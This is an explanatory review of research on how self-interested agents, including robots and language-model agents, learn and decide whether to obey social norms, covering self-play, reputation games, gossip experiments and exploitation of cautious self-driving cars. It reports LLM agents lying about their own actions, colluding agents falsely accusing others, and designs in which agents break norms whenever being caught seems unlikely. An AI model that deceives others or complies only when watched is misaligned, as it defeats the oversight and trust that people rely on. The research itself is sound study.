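### Which convention does this group follow?

Conventions are often easier to learn because self-interest already gives an agent a reason to follow them. A driver who knows that people keep to one side of the road only needs to find out which side.

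Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used this idea for agents that train in simulation before they join a real group. In self-play, an agent practises with other learners until they settle into an equilibrium. Ten simulated drivers might all learn to keep left, which works perfectly until one of them joins a group that keeps right. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore gave the learners a few observations of the real group and trained them to maximise

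*reward in self-play + λ × log-probability of the observed actions*

where λ sets the weight of the observations. The second term rewards a learner for making the choices that the group's members made in the same situations. In the simplest version of the method, the observations only change where learning starts. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that in games where each player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the others follow it, this never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and the right observation makes it reachable from more starting points.

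One of the method's three test tasks was a traffic game in which drivers earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Ordinary self-play produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. Twenty observations, two for each of ten drivers, were enough to guide a learner to the convention of the group it would join. Imitation alone failed with so few examples, presumably because they didn't cover most situations on the road.

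In another task, a speaker had to use one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so agents that had trained separately couldn't understand each other. A speaker could learn the code by imitation alone, but a listener needed self-play as well.

The last task was a stag hunt. Two agents could each eat plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting alone earned nothing. Under ordinary self-play the agents never learned to hunt together, because going after the stag isn't worthwhile while the partner is still unskilled. When they were also given a moderate number of observations of a hunter, they often learned to. In this case, knowing another group's convention led self-interested learners to a better outcome than they found by themselves.

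*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, a follow-up from 2020, also addressed the problem of joining a group with an existing convention. Both works deal with conventions that each agent wants to follow once it knows them, and Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicts of interest to future research. This is a serious limitation for norms that an agent would do better to break. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so no amount of observation can guide self-play to a cooperative one. A robot trained this way might copy a few tool returns, but self-play would train it to drop its tools again as long as doing so earned a higher reward.

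### Learning norms from text

All the agents described above had to observe the group they were joining. Language models can learn about many groups in advance, because their training text contains many examples of people describing, praising and criticising behaviour.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn this way. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and had the models estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than any participant's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

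The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they were predicting the average while the participants gave their own views. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. The models tended to make similar mistakes, so asking a second model may not catch them.

Later work found larger gaps. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated how much the societies differ. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that people tend to prefer restraint, but models overestimate how much they punish and intervene. A self-interested agent that relied on such a model would probably overestimate the risk of breaking a norm, and might obey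 even when the risk was low.

Training on text may pass on motives as well as knowledge. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which a model reads that several other participants all gave the same wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. It often switches to their answer, even though the other participants are only lines of text and can't reward or punish it. Bito and colleagues found that five of six models conformed more when there was a social reason to, such as when a vote was public instead of secret or would count in a performance review.

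In what Anagnou and Salge call an "emulated stake", a language model acts as if other people's approval mattered to it, because it learned from the writing of people who cared about approval. They found that most experiments on norms among language models can't reveal such stakes, because the researchers tell the models what to aim for. So a language model can know a group's norms without sharing the group's aims, but its training may have given it some of those aims too.

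### Is self-interest itself learned?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people act by completing patterns they have learned from their society, much as a language model continues a text. Joel Leibo also worked on the classifier norm model and the poisonous-berry experiment, in which agents maximise a numerical reward, but the new theory does without reward.

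For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation of the story is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She doesn't have to calculate the value of either fruit. According to the theory, people in many situations in effect ask themselves, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

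On this theory, people follow a convention because of the weight of precedent, and would act differently if they remembered different precedents. A behaviour is normative if people across a wide society, including strangers, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Sanctions work mainly by giving people information. If someone complains to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Leibo and colleagues conjecture from the theory that newcomers should be able to learn norms by observing sanctions.

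The theory treats rational choice as another learned pattern. Listing the options, predicting their consequences and picking the one with the highest expected value is a procedure that certain communities teach and enforce. For instance, a manager who can't justify a decision with a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Other communities rely on other procedures. In one study, Hadza bow makers made effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in their design, and many justified their choices by saying that this was how the Hadza did it. The theory also holds that people learn their preferences from experience and from others, instead of having them from the start.

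If this is right, a person without everything society had taught them would not be purely self-interested, because people learn from others both what to count as a gain and that they ought to maximise it. The formula with α = 0 might still describe how a trader behaves at work, but that trader would be following the norms of a trading floor.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains everything that theories based on reward explain, with fewer assumptions. They don't deny that incentives affect what people do. But it is doubtful that their theory assumes less. A theory based on reward has to specify what people want, while theirs requires a network that has absorbed a whole culture, and such a network could be made to fit almost any behaviour. Their theory also starts with people who already have a culture, so it explains little about where the first norms came from.

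The theory also leaves open the possibility of purely self-interested agents. The agents in the berry experiment started with random networks and no culture, maximised their own points and still learned a taboo. For such agents, α is zero by design.

The theory is more relevant to agents built on language models. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model prompted to maximise quarterly profits will continue with the kind of actions that its training text associates with that goal. The same model might share if its prompt described a generous colleague. Its spite weight would then depend partly on its role, so a designer who measured the weight in one role couldn't assume it would be the same in another.

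## When does it pay a selfish agent to obey a costly norm?

An agent that has learned a group's norms still has to decide whether to obey them. If it cares only about its own payoff, the simplest rule is to obey when

*gain from breaking the norm < probability of getting caught × sanction*

Suppose a warehouse robot saves 2 minutes by leaving a drill on the floor, but a supervisor that catches it will lock it out of the tool store for 10 minutes. The robot does better on average by leaving the drill if the chance of getting caught is below 20%, and by putting it back if the chance is higher. The robot acts on its own estimate of that chance, so one that wrongly believes a camera is watching will obey too.

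A selfish agent may obey a norm in one situation and break it in another, because the gain from obeying varies. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, simulated agents that decide whether to let their owners' phones ring. Answering an urgent call from a friend gives the owner a payoff of 1 and missing it gives −0.5, so obeying a norm against taking calls in meetings lowers the payoff by 1.5. An agent that counts only its owner's payoff will let the phone ring unless it expects a sanction worse than that, and a colleague's scowl may not be enough. For a casual call from a stranger, answering gives −1.5 and ignoring it gives 1.5, so the agent obeys the norm even without a sanction.

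Some of the agents could also explain a violation by citing other norms that supported it, and a bystander who accepted the explanation would not punish them. In a society whose members gave equal weight to everyone's payoffs, agents that couldn't explain themselves settled on fairly cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls, while agents that could explain themselves settled on ringing for every call. An accepted explanation lowers the expected sanction, so a selfish agent has a reason to learn which explanations its group accepts.

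### Building the choice into an agent

Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots never face this choice, because they follow the traffic law in their programs. Later designs, known as deliberative normative agents, store norms as explicit knowledge that the agent can reason about. A norm influences which goals and plans the agent chooses, but the agent can still decide to break it. Breaking a norm can even help the group, for example when a robot has to drive the wrong way down a lane to avoid a falling shelf.

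Some designs store what an agent wants separately from what the group wants from it, so that the agent can disobey a norm. If norms instead removed forbidden goals before the agent considered them, it would obey whenever it could. A diner, for example, may want to smoke after a meal and also know that the restaurant forbids it. An agent that stores both the desire and the obligation can compare them, and its designer can decide which takes priority. A selfish agent puts its desires first, while a socially responsible one puts its obligations first.

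Always putting desires first is a poor strategy, however, because the agent will break a norm even when the sanction is certain and outweighs the gain. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) describe "norm-aware" agents that consider their goals, the norms and the sanctions together before they choose a plan. Such an agent may break a norm and accept the sanction if this serves it better overall. For example, a delivery robot might block a fire exit for a minute and pay the fine, because a late delivery would cost it more.

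This amounts to applying the compliance inequality to whole plans, which produces strategic compliance in a selfish agent. A designer could instead give the agent a cruder rule, such as obeying every norm that carries any sanction. The agent would not have to estimate its chances of getting caught, but it would miss some profitable violations. Under either rule, the agent has no reason to obey a costly norm that nobody enforces.

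### What is a good reputation worth?

Many groups have no supervisor to impose sanctions, but their members can still refuse to help those who have refused to help others. Helping those who are known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, and researchers often study it with the donation game. Each round pairs a donor with a recipient, and the donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b. If they play only once, a selfish donor gives nothing.

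Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely and the agents alternate between the two roles, with a new partner each time. If donors help only recipients in good standing, an agent that refuses to give saves c now but loses b in the next round. With a discount factor of δ, that future benefit is worth δb now, so giving pays when

*δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b*

Suppose one robot can spend 1 minute handing over a tool to save another 5 minutes of searching. The ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, is then 0.2, and even a fairly impatient robot is better off helping.

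The same compliance inequality applies here, with the loss of future help as the sanction. If the group hears about a refusal only with probability p, giving is in an agent's interest when c ≤ pδb. For the robots above, with δ = 0.99, the group needs to hear about roughly 20% of refusals.

That calculation assumes that a robot can regain its good standing by helping the next time it is a donor. If a single refusal ruined its standing for good, it would lose every later exchange as well. A donor in good standing that keeps giving can expect

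*−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)*

With δ = 0.99 this comes to about 198 minutes, while a robot that refuses and loses its standing gets nothing from then on. The minimum discount factor is still c/b, because the sum is positive exactly when δb > c. But because a patient robot has so much more to lose, it would give even if the group heard about only one refusal in 200.

All this depends on donors being willing to punish. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe several rules that a group might use to update a donor's standing:

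| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor that refuses to help a known cheat loses its own standing. A selfish donor that values its standing would rather help the cheat, so the threat of punishment is not credible. Simple standing and stern judging solve this by letting donors refuse cheats without losing standing. Shunning is harsher, because a donor that meets a recipient in bad standing ends up in bad standing itself, whatever it does.

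Even with a sensible rule and patient agents, cooperation is not certain. If everyone else refuses to help, an agent who helps loses c and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is always an equilibrium. Smit and Santos simulated agents that learned by trial and error. When the benefit of help was low, the agents reached cooperation only if some were helping at the start.

They also divided the agents into two groups that could treat insiders and outsiders differently. A majority could sustain cooperation despite a minority that refused to help, but a minority couldn't sustain it even among themselves if the majority refused. A selfish agent therefore needs to know whether enough of the others reward those who help, as well as the values of δ, c and b.

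### The problem of the last round

Suppose everyone knows that the game will end after 36 rounds. In round 36 a good reputation is worthless, so a selfish donor refuses to help. In round 35 everyone can foresee that donors will refuse in round 36 whatever the recipient's reputation, so a selfish donor refuses then too. The same reasoning applies to round 34 and every earlier round, back to the first.

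*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents know when their interactions will end, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for all of them to refuse to cooperate every time. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is the best response to the others' plans from every point in the game onwards. The result holds however patient the agents are, and even if they all see everything that happens. For example, if all the robots in a warehouse know that it will close on Friday, none of them has a selfish reason to hand over a tool on Monday.

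The argument fails if nobody knows which round will be the last. With a 99% chance of another round, an agent always has future cooperation to lose. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* tested this with people by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided whether play continued with games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and its effect was close to what the theory predicts.

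### Gossip among selfish language models

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether language models respond to these incentives. They told each agent in its prompt that it was rational and far-sighted and that its utility was only its own expected payoff. Nine agents played the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay a donor directly, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the version with gossip, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

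The researchers tested seven models but count eight because they ran one in two modes. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The table shows how often donors gave. The discount factor was 0.99 in the first two columns of results.

| | Known end, with gossip | No end, no gossip | No end, gossip, δ = 0.1 | No end, gossip, δ = 0.5 | No end, gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
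| **Can giving pay, according to Zhu and colleagues?** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Chat models** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 96% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode (2025) | 0% | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 0% | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (2025) | 54% | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
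| o4-mini (2025) | 2% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (2025) | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (2025) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |

In games with a known end and no gossip, seven of the eight never gave. (The figures for GPT-4o mini in this condition are identical to its results in a different game, so they are probably a mistake.)

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while some chat models cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The evidence is strong for o4-mini and for DeepSeek in thinking mode. In theory, giving starts to benefit a selfish agent at a discount factor (δ) of 0.2, and o4-mini gave 1% of the time at δ = 0.1 and 97% of the time at δ = 0.5. GPT-4o mini almost always gave when there was gossip, whatever the discount factor and even when the game had a known end.

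The other two reasoning models, Kimi and Qwen, fit less well. Kimi gave about half the time at δ = 0.1, when it couldn't gain by giving. At δ = 0.99, both gave less often than three of the four chat models. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some are very uncertain. Qwen's 69%, for instance, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

The agents also wrote short justifications of their choices. At δ = 0.5, DeepSeek in thinking mode calculated the value of cooperating as about 2, which matches the formula (0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. It calculated the value of refusing as about −0.333. That would be correct for an agent that refused once and then kept giving without getting anything back, but an agent that stopped giving would get 0. DeepSeek's comparison was therefore slightly off, though it led to the right choice.

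Groups of agents that followed their incentives sometimes earned less than groups that didn't. In the game with gossip and a known end, agents running on GPT-4o mini cooperated and earned an average of 1.92 per round out of a possible 2, while those running on reasoning models earned almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues call such cooperation irrational, and any one of the GPT-4o mini agents could have gained by refusing to cooperate in the last round.

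In the games with "no end", the researchers told the agents that rounds would continue indefinitely and that no pair would meet twice. These could not both be true, because nine agents can form only 36 different pairs, and the researchers stopped after 36 rounds. An agent that counted the names in the message log could have worked out that it would have only eight encounters, and then reasoned backwards from the last one. The high rates of giving suggest that most agents believed the prompt. The results therefore show how models respond to being told that a game is endless. A random ending like Dal Bó's would have avoided the contradiction.

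The prompts also gave hints by pointing out that future agents might act on past messages and, in the main version, explaining how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode still gave every time, but LLaMA's rate of giving fell from 94% to 58%.

Another test replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini gave only 20% of the time. One donor justified not giving by saying that a signal nobody could interpret would not bring it future help. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, the rate rose to 99%. So a selfish agent has reason to care about its reputation only if the agents share a convention about what the reputation signals mean.

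Zhu and colleagues also added a greedy agent that never gave and never gossiped. The other agents gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals spread. In a separate test, two colluders never gave, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders.

Zhu and colleagues report that capable agents checked gossip against their own experience. No pair met twice, so an agent had no first-hand knowledge of its next partner. But if it had helped someone who then accused it of refusing, it could tell that the accuser was lying. Two liars are relatively easy to catch this way, but a larger alliance might be harder to catch.

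In another version, donors could post their own accounts of what they had done. DeepSeek in thinking mode always gave and always told the truth. Qwen never gave, and told the truth in only 36% of rounds. One of its justifications was that nobody had a track record yet, so other agents might not know whom to believe. But every donor in the group refused to give, so they all earned nothing.

Gossip also worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where a seller saved 1 by supplying poor goods, whatever the buyer chose. Public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% among agents running on DeepSeek in thinking mode. But o4-mini supplied high-quality goods 82% of the time even without reviews, when it had nothing to gain. A model that follows incentives closely in one game may not do so in another.

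### Can selfish agents cooperate without gossip?

Economists showed in the 1990s that cooperation can be sustained even if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The recipient can respond to a refusal by changing how it treats other agents, who may then change how they treat others. Zhu and colleagues claim that universal refusal is the only equilibrium in this setting, even in an endless game. They argue that a refusal has no consequences for the donor because the recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else can react to something they didn't see, but this overlooks how the recipient's response can spread.

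Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, describes a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to it personally. Members are randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma and can't recognise one another. Each cooperates until it encounters a defection, and from then on defects against everyone. If A cheats B, B cheats its next partner, C, who cheats D, and so on. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a group of eight, defection takes at least three rounds to spread to everyone. Sooner or later A meets someone who defects because of what A did. If A is patient enough, this future loss outweighs the gain from cheating.

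B might not go along with this "contagion". After the first round, only A and B have defected or seen a defection, so most of the others will still cooperate with B. If B now cheats C, it gains immediately but hastens the collapse of the cooperation it benefits from. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori's result requires the loss from cooperating with a defector to be very large, so that B will not risk cooperating. In a large group, the loss has to be implausibly large.

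Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. After each round all the players see the same random number, and a high number means an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Rare amnesties give A a strong reason not to cheat, but they also give B a strong reason not to spread the damage by defecting. Ellison showed that at some frequency of amnesties, A is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. B then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference once others are defecting, so the threat to A is credible. This works in any prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough.

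The players can do without the random number by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and responding to a defection only within the game where it happened. The long gaps between a game's rounds make its future payoffs less valuable, which softens the punishment much as an amnesty does.

Zhu and colleagues exclude contagion from their proof by assuming that agents react to third parties only on the basis of public information. They also assume that no pair ever meets twice, which in an endless game requires an unlimited supply of new partners. In a group that large, the chain of defections would almost never get back to the agent that started it. So their conclusion is plausible when agents always meet strangers, but not in a fixed group whose members keep meeting, such as the robots in a warehouse.

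But contagion is a fragile basis for cooperation. In Kandori's version, a single mistake eventually ends cooperation for everyone. Ellison's version with amnesties can tolerate occasional random mistakes. Agents that always defect are a bigger problem, because they restart the contagion after every amnesty. An agent that believes there are several such defectors has little reason to resume cooperating.

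Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that even a small fraction of agents committed to fixed behaviour destroys contagion equilibria. The robot that never returns its tools would be such an agent. They add that people in laboratory experiments don't behave as contagion predicts.

Heller and Mohlin propose a sturdier arrangement, in which each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions. Agents cooperate with partners who have a clean record, defect against those with two or more recorded defections, and sometimes defect against those with one. This can work if defecting gains an agent more against a defector than against a cooperator. If defecting gains more against a cooperator, a clean record invites defection, and only universal defection is stable. A donation game in which both players can give falls exactly on the boundary between these cases, because refusing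 to give saves a player c whatever the other does.

Heller and Mohlin also found a kind of record that can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It shows only how the partner treated those who cooperated with it. An agent can therefore defect against a defector without damaging its own record. Simple standing has the same advantage over image scoring.

Contagion is harder to sustain in markets, because a buyer who receives poor goods may gain nothing immediately by boycotting the next seller. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a solution for large communities of patient agents. As Pei describes it, a cheated buyer carries on as normal until a scheduled later phase, and starts its boycott only when it can expect many others to have been affected too. Cooperation without reviews is therefore possible in principle, but every buyer and seller would have to know the schedule and trust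 the others to follow it.

Reviews are much simpler, and so are the labels in Kandori's other main result. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. A warehouse could license each robot, suspend the licence when the robot leaves a tool on the floor, and have the other robots help only those with a valid licence.

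## How can an agent profit from the norm-following of others?

A selfish robot has reason to return its tools if the others would otherwise stop helping it. If they would help it anyway, it can leave its own tools on the floor and still count on finding theirs, because the rule specifies where they go. Any social law lets outsiders who know it predict what law-abiding agents will do. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that a robot's designer can use this information when writing its program, so the robot itself doesn't need to be clever.

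They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which the law is to cooperate:

| | B obeys | B breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **A breaks the law** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

Many agents play this game repeatedly, each time with a random partner. If everyone obeys the law, each agent gets 2 per game. A newcomer that breaks the law gets 10 against every agent that conforms, 8 more than it would get by obeying, while its partner gets −10. If the others conform whatever happens, the newcomer can keep doing this forever.

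### How many punishers does a group need?

To remedy this, Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the first designer turn some of the law-abiding robots into punishers. A punisher obeys the law until it learns that another agent has broken it. From then on, it tries to minimize that agent's payoff, regardless of the effect on its own.

The offender will make its best reply to whatever the punisher does, and the lowest payoff the punisher can still force on it is called its minimax value. If the punisher cooperates, the offender can get 10. If the punisher defects, the offender gets −10 by cooperating and −5 by defecting, so its minimax value is −5, which is 7 less than it would get if everyone obeyed. In some games, the punisher has to randomise to hold the offender to its minimax value. For instance, a robot guarding two exits can't always block the same one.

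A lawbreaker thus gains 8 against each plain conformer and loses 7 against each punisher. With *p* punishers and *c* plain conformers, breaking the law is a losing strategy when

*7p > 8c, or p/c > 8/7*

Punishers must therefore make up more than 8/15 of the law-abiding agents, or about 53%. In a warehouse with 30 law-abiding robots, that means at least 17. If the threat deters every agent from breaking the law, the punishers never have to act.

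The designer could make every robot a punisher, but punishers are harder to program because they have to detect violations and switch strategies. A harsher punishment reduces the number of punishers needed. If a lawbreaker gains *g* from each conformer and loses *l* to each punisher, the share of punishers has to exceed *g*/(*g* + *l*) to make lawbreaking unprofitable. With a gain of 8, raising the loss from 7 to 72 lowers the threshold from 53% to 10%.

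The designer can also choose a law that is less tempting to break. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 0 each instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The agents' combined payoff is then 0 whether both cooperate or one loses 10 so that the other gains 10, so the designer could make either outcome the law. If the law requires both to cooperate, a lawbreaker gains 10 against each conformer, and more than two-thirds of the group must be punishers. If the law instead assigns the roles of gaining and losing 10 at random, an agent gains 10 half the time by obeying, and breaking the law the other half of the time can only reduce its loss from 10 to 5. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula, the share of punishers then only has to exceed one-third.

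These calculations assume that punishers see or hear about every violation. If a punisher recognises an offender only two-thirds of the time, more than 80% of the group must be punishers in the original game, instead of 53%. If it recognises offenders less than 8/15 of the time, even a group made up entirely of punishers is not enough. The calculations also ignore what an offender gains before the punishers find out, which hardly matters in an endless game but matters a lot if the newcomer plans to leave after a day.

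The newcomer also has to know about the threat. If its designer has never heard of the punishers, they will have to punish it, and both sides will get −5 each time. An agent that learns by trial and error may discover the threat. Brafman and Tennenholtz found that a teacher playing tit-for-tat was very successful at getting one common type of learning program, the Q-learner, to cooperate.

Finally, the newcomer has to act alone and care only about its own expected payoff. Several offenders could tell one another which robots are punishers, and if they could also hide their violations from those robots, they could cheat the plain conformers without risk. A spiteful offender would be harder to deter, because it also values the harm it does.

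### Choosing the rule that favours oneself

An agent can also profit from norms without breaking them. Groups often have several norms that could apply to the same situation, and an agent that knows them all can appeal to whichever suits it best.

In *Equity or equality?*, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had pairs of people transcribe text for money. The Typist did more of the work than the Checker and then decided how to split the pay. An equal split follows the rule that everyone should get the same, while a split of 75% to 25% follows the rule that pay should match work.

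In the first experiment, 81% of Typists took the larger share, according to The Statesman, a student newspaper. They had done more work, so this alone doesn't show much. But Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* reports that Typists also rated matching pay to work as the fairer rule, while Checkers rated equality as fairer. When the researchers asked people for their views before and after assigning the roles, those views shifted within minutes towards the rule that paid them more.

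In the last experiment, both people typed the same amount, so the Typist could no longer justify taking more. Only 22% of Typists took the larger share, although nothing prevented the rest from doing so. An agent with a spite weight, α, of zero would have taken 75% every time. Most of these Typists seem to have cared about fairness but had a biased view of what it required.

Some people switch between rules more systematically. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one already has $4 more than the other. They could split the $10 equally, or they could equalise their total wealth by giving $3 to the richer person and $7 to the poorer one. The richer person does better under the first rule and the poorer person under the second. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* describes "Moral Opportunists", who reduce inequality but always follow whichever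 of these two rules costs them less.

The bias has limits. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, richer and poorer players said what each should contribute to a shared fund. Poorer players favoured progressive contributions, which require relatively more from the rich, in 23% of their answers, compared with 7% for richer players. Richer players favoured regressive contributions in 32% of their answers, compared with 15% for poorer players. But about 60% of the answers in each group favoured neither, and the average proportion that players thought each side should pay did not differ significantly between the groups.

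### Exploiting polite machines

Courtesy is easy to exploit because agents usually extend it before the other side has done anything to earn it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people are more willing to take advantage of a courteous machine than of a courteous person.

In their Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then return the trust, so that both get 70, or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. Betrayal therefore earns the second player an extra 30 points, worth 60 cents. The researchers told some participants that their partner was another person and others that it was an AI system designed to reason much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as people had.

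American second players returned the trust of 75% of humans but only 34% of AI agents. They had expected both kinds of partner to cooperate about equally often (79% and 83%), so distrust doesn't explain the difference. In a later version, participants who were told that the AI was earning money for an institution still exploited it.

A follow-up study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), repeated two of the games in Japan. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

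| Game | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player (US) | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player (Japan) | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (US) | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Japan) | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken (US) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt (US) | 86% | 80% |

The stag hunt helps distinguish self-interest from spite. Abandoning a cooperative partner cuts the player's own payoff from 100 to 50 and the partner's from 100 to 0, so only a player with α above ½ would do it. Most Americans cooperated with the machine in this game, so they were probably not trying to beat it. In the Trust game, by contrast, a player who follows no norm needs considerable goodwill (α below −3/7) to return trust. Most of the Americans treated the machine roughly as a purely self-interested agent (α = 0) would treat anyone.

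Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and Japanese participants at 2.5. Among Japanese participants, the gap between humans and machines in the Trust game was not statistically significant, though a small one may exist. The participants were online workers playing single games for small sums, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings. But the difference between the countries suggests that a machine's vulnerability to exploitation depends partly on whether the people around it think norms of fairness apply to machines.

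### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars encounter strangers who may not return their courtesy. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of chicken. Today, even where pedestrians have the right of way, they usually let cars go first, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver and some drivers are drunk or distracted.

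Even a small risk can have this effect. Suppose stepping out now would save a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid a collision. Waiting is then better if the chance that the car won't stop is more than 1 in 100,000. A car that always stops removes even this small risk. In an earlier summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross wherever they like, children play basketball in the street and traffic is gridlocked. Self-driving cars might also exploit each other by cutting in wherever they can predict that the other car will brake.

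The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that this argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. If they can't, they have to allow for a careless driver in any car. Careless drivers then unintentionally act like Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishers, and the cautious cars benefit from the fear these drivers cause.

Some people behave as Millard-Ball predicted. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes out of turn ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs because she knows they will stop.

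Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same behaviour in Waymo's road data. They compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained when they compared only cases where the cars behind were travelling at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9% of cases, against 14%).

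The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting the car's caution, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, so that a shorter gap is safe enough. A simpler explanation may be speed. The typical driver who cut in front of a Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of a human, and a car that is pulling away faster needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the higher speed as a sign of exploitation, but it could account for some of the shorter gaps even if drivers weren't exploiting the car's caution.

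The other evidence is mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews research in which drivers merged abruptly in front of self-driving cars, along with an objection that drivers respond to their trust in the technology and not to how the car drives. The studies of pedestrians in *Wait or cross?* (2026) also conflict. In an Australian survey, people were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a self-driving car than in front of a human driver. In a French virtual-reality experiment, participants hesitated longer before crossing in front of a self-driving car.

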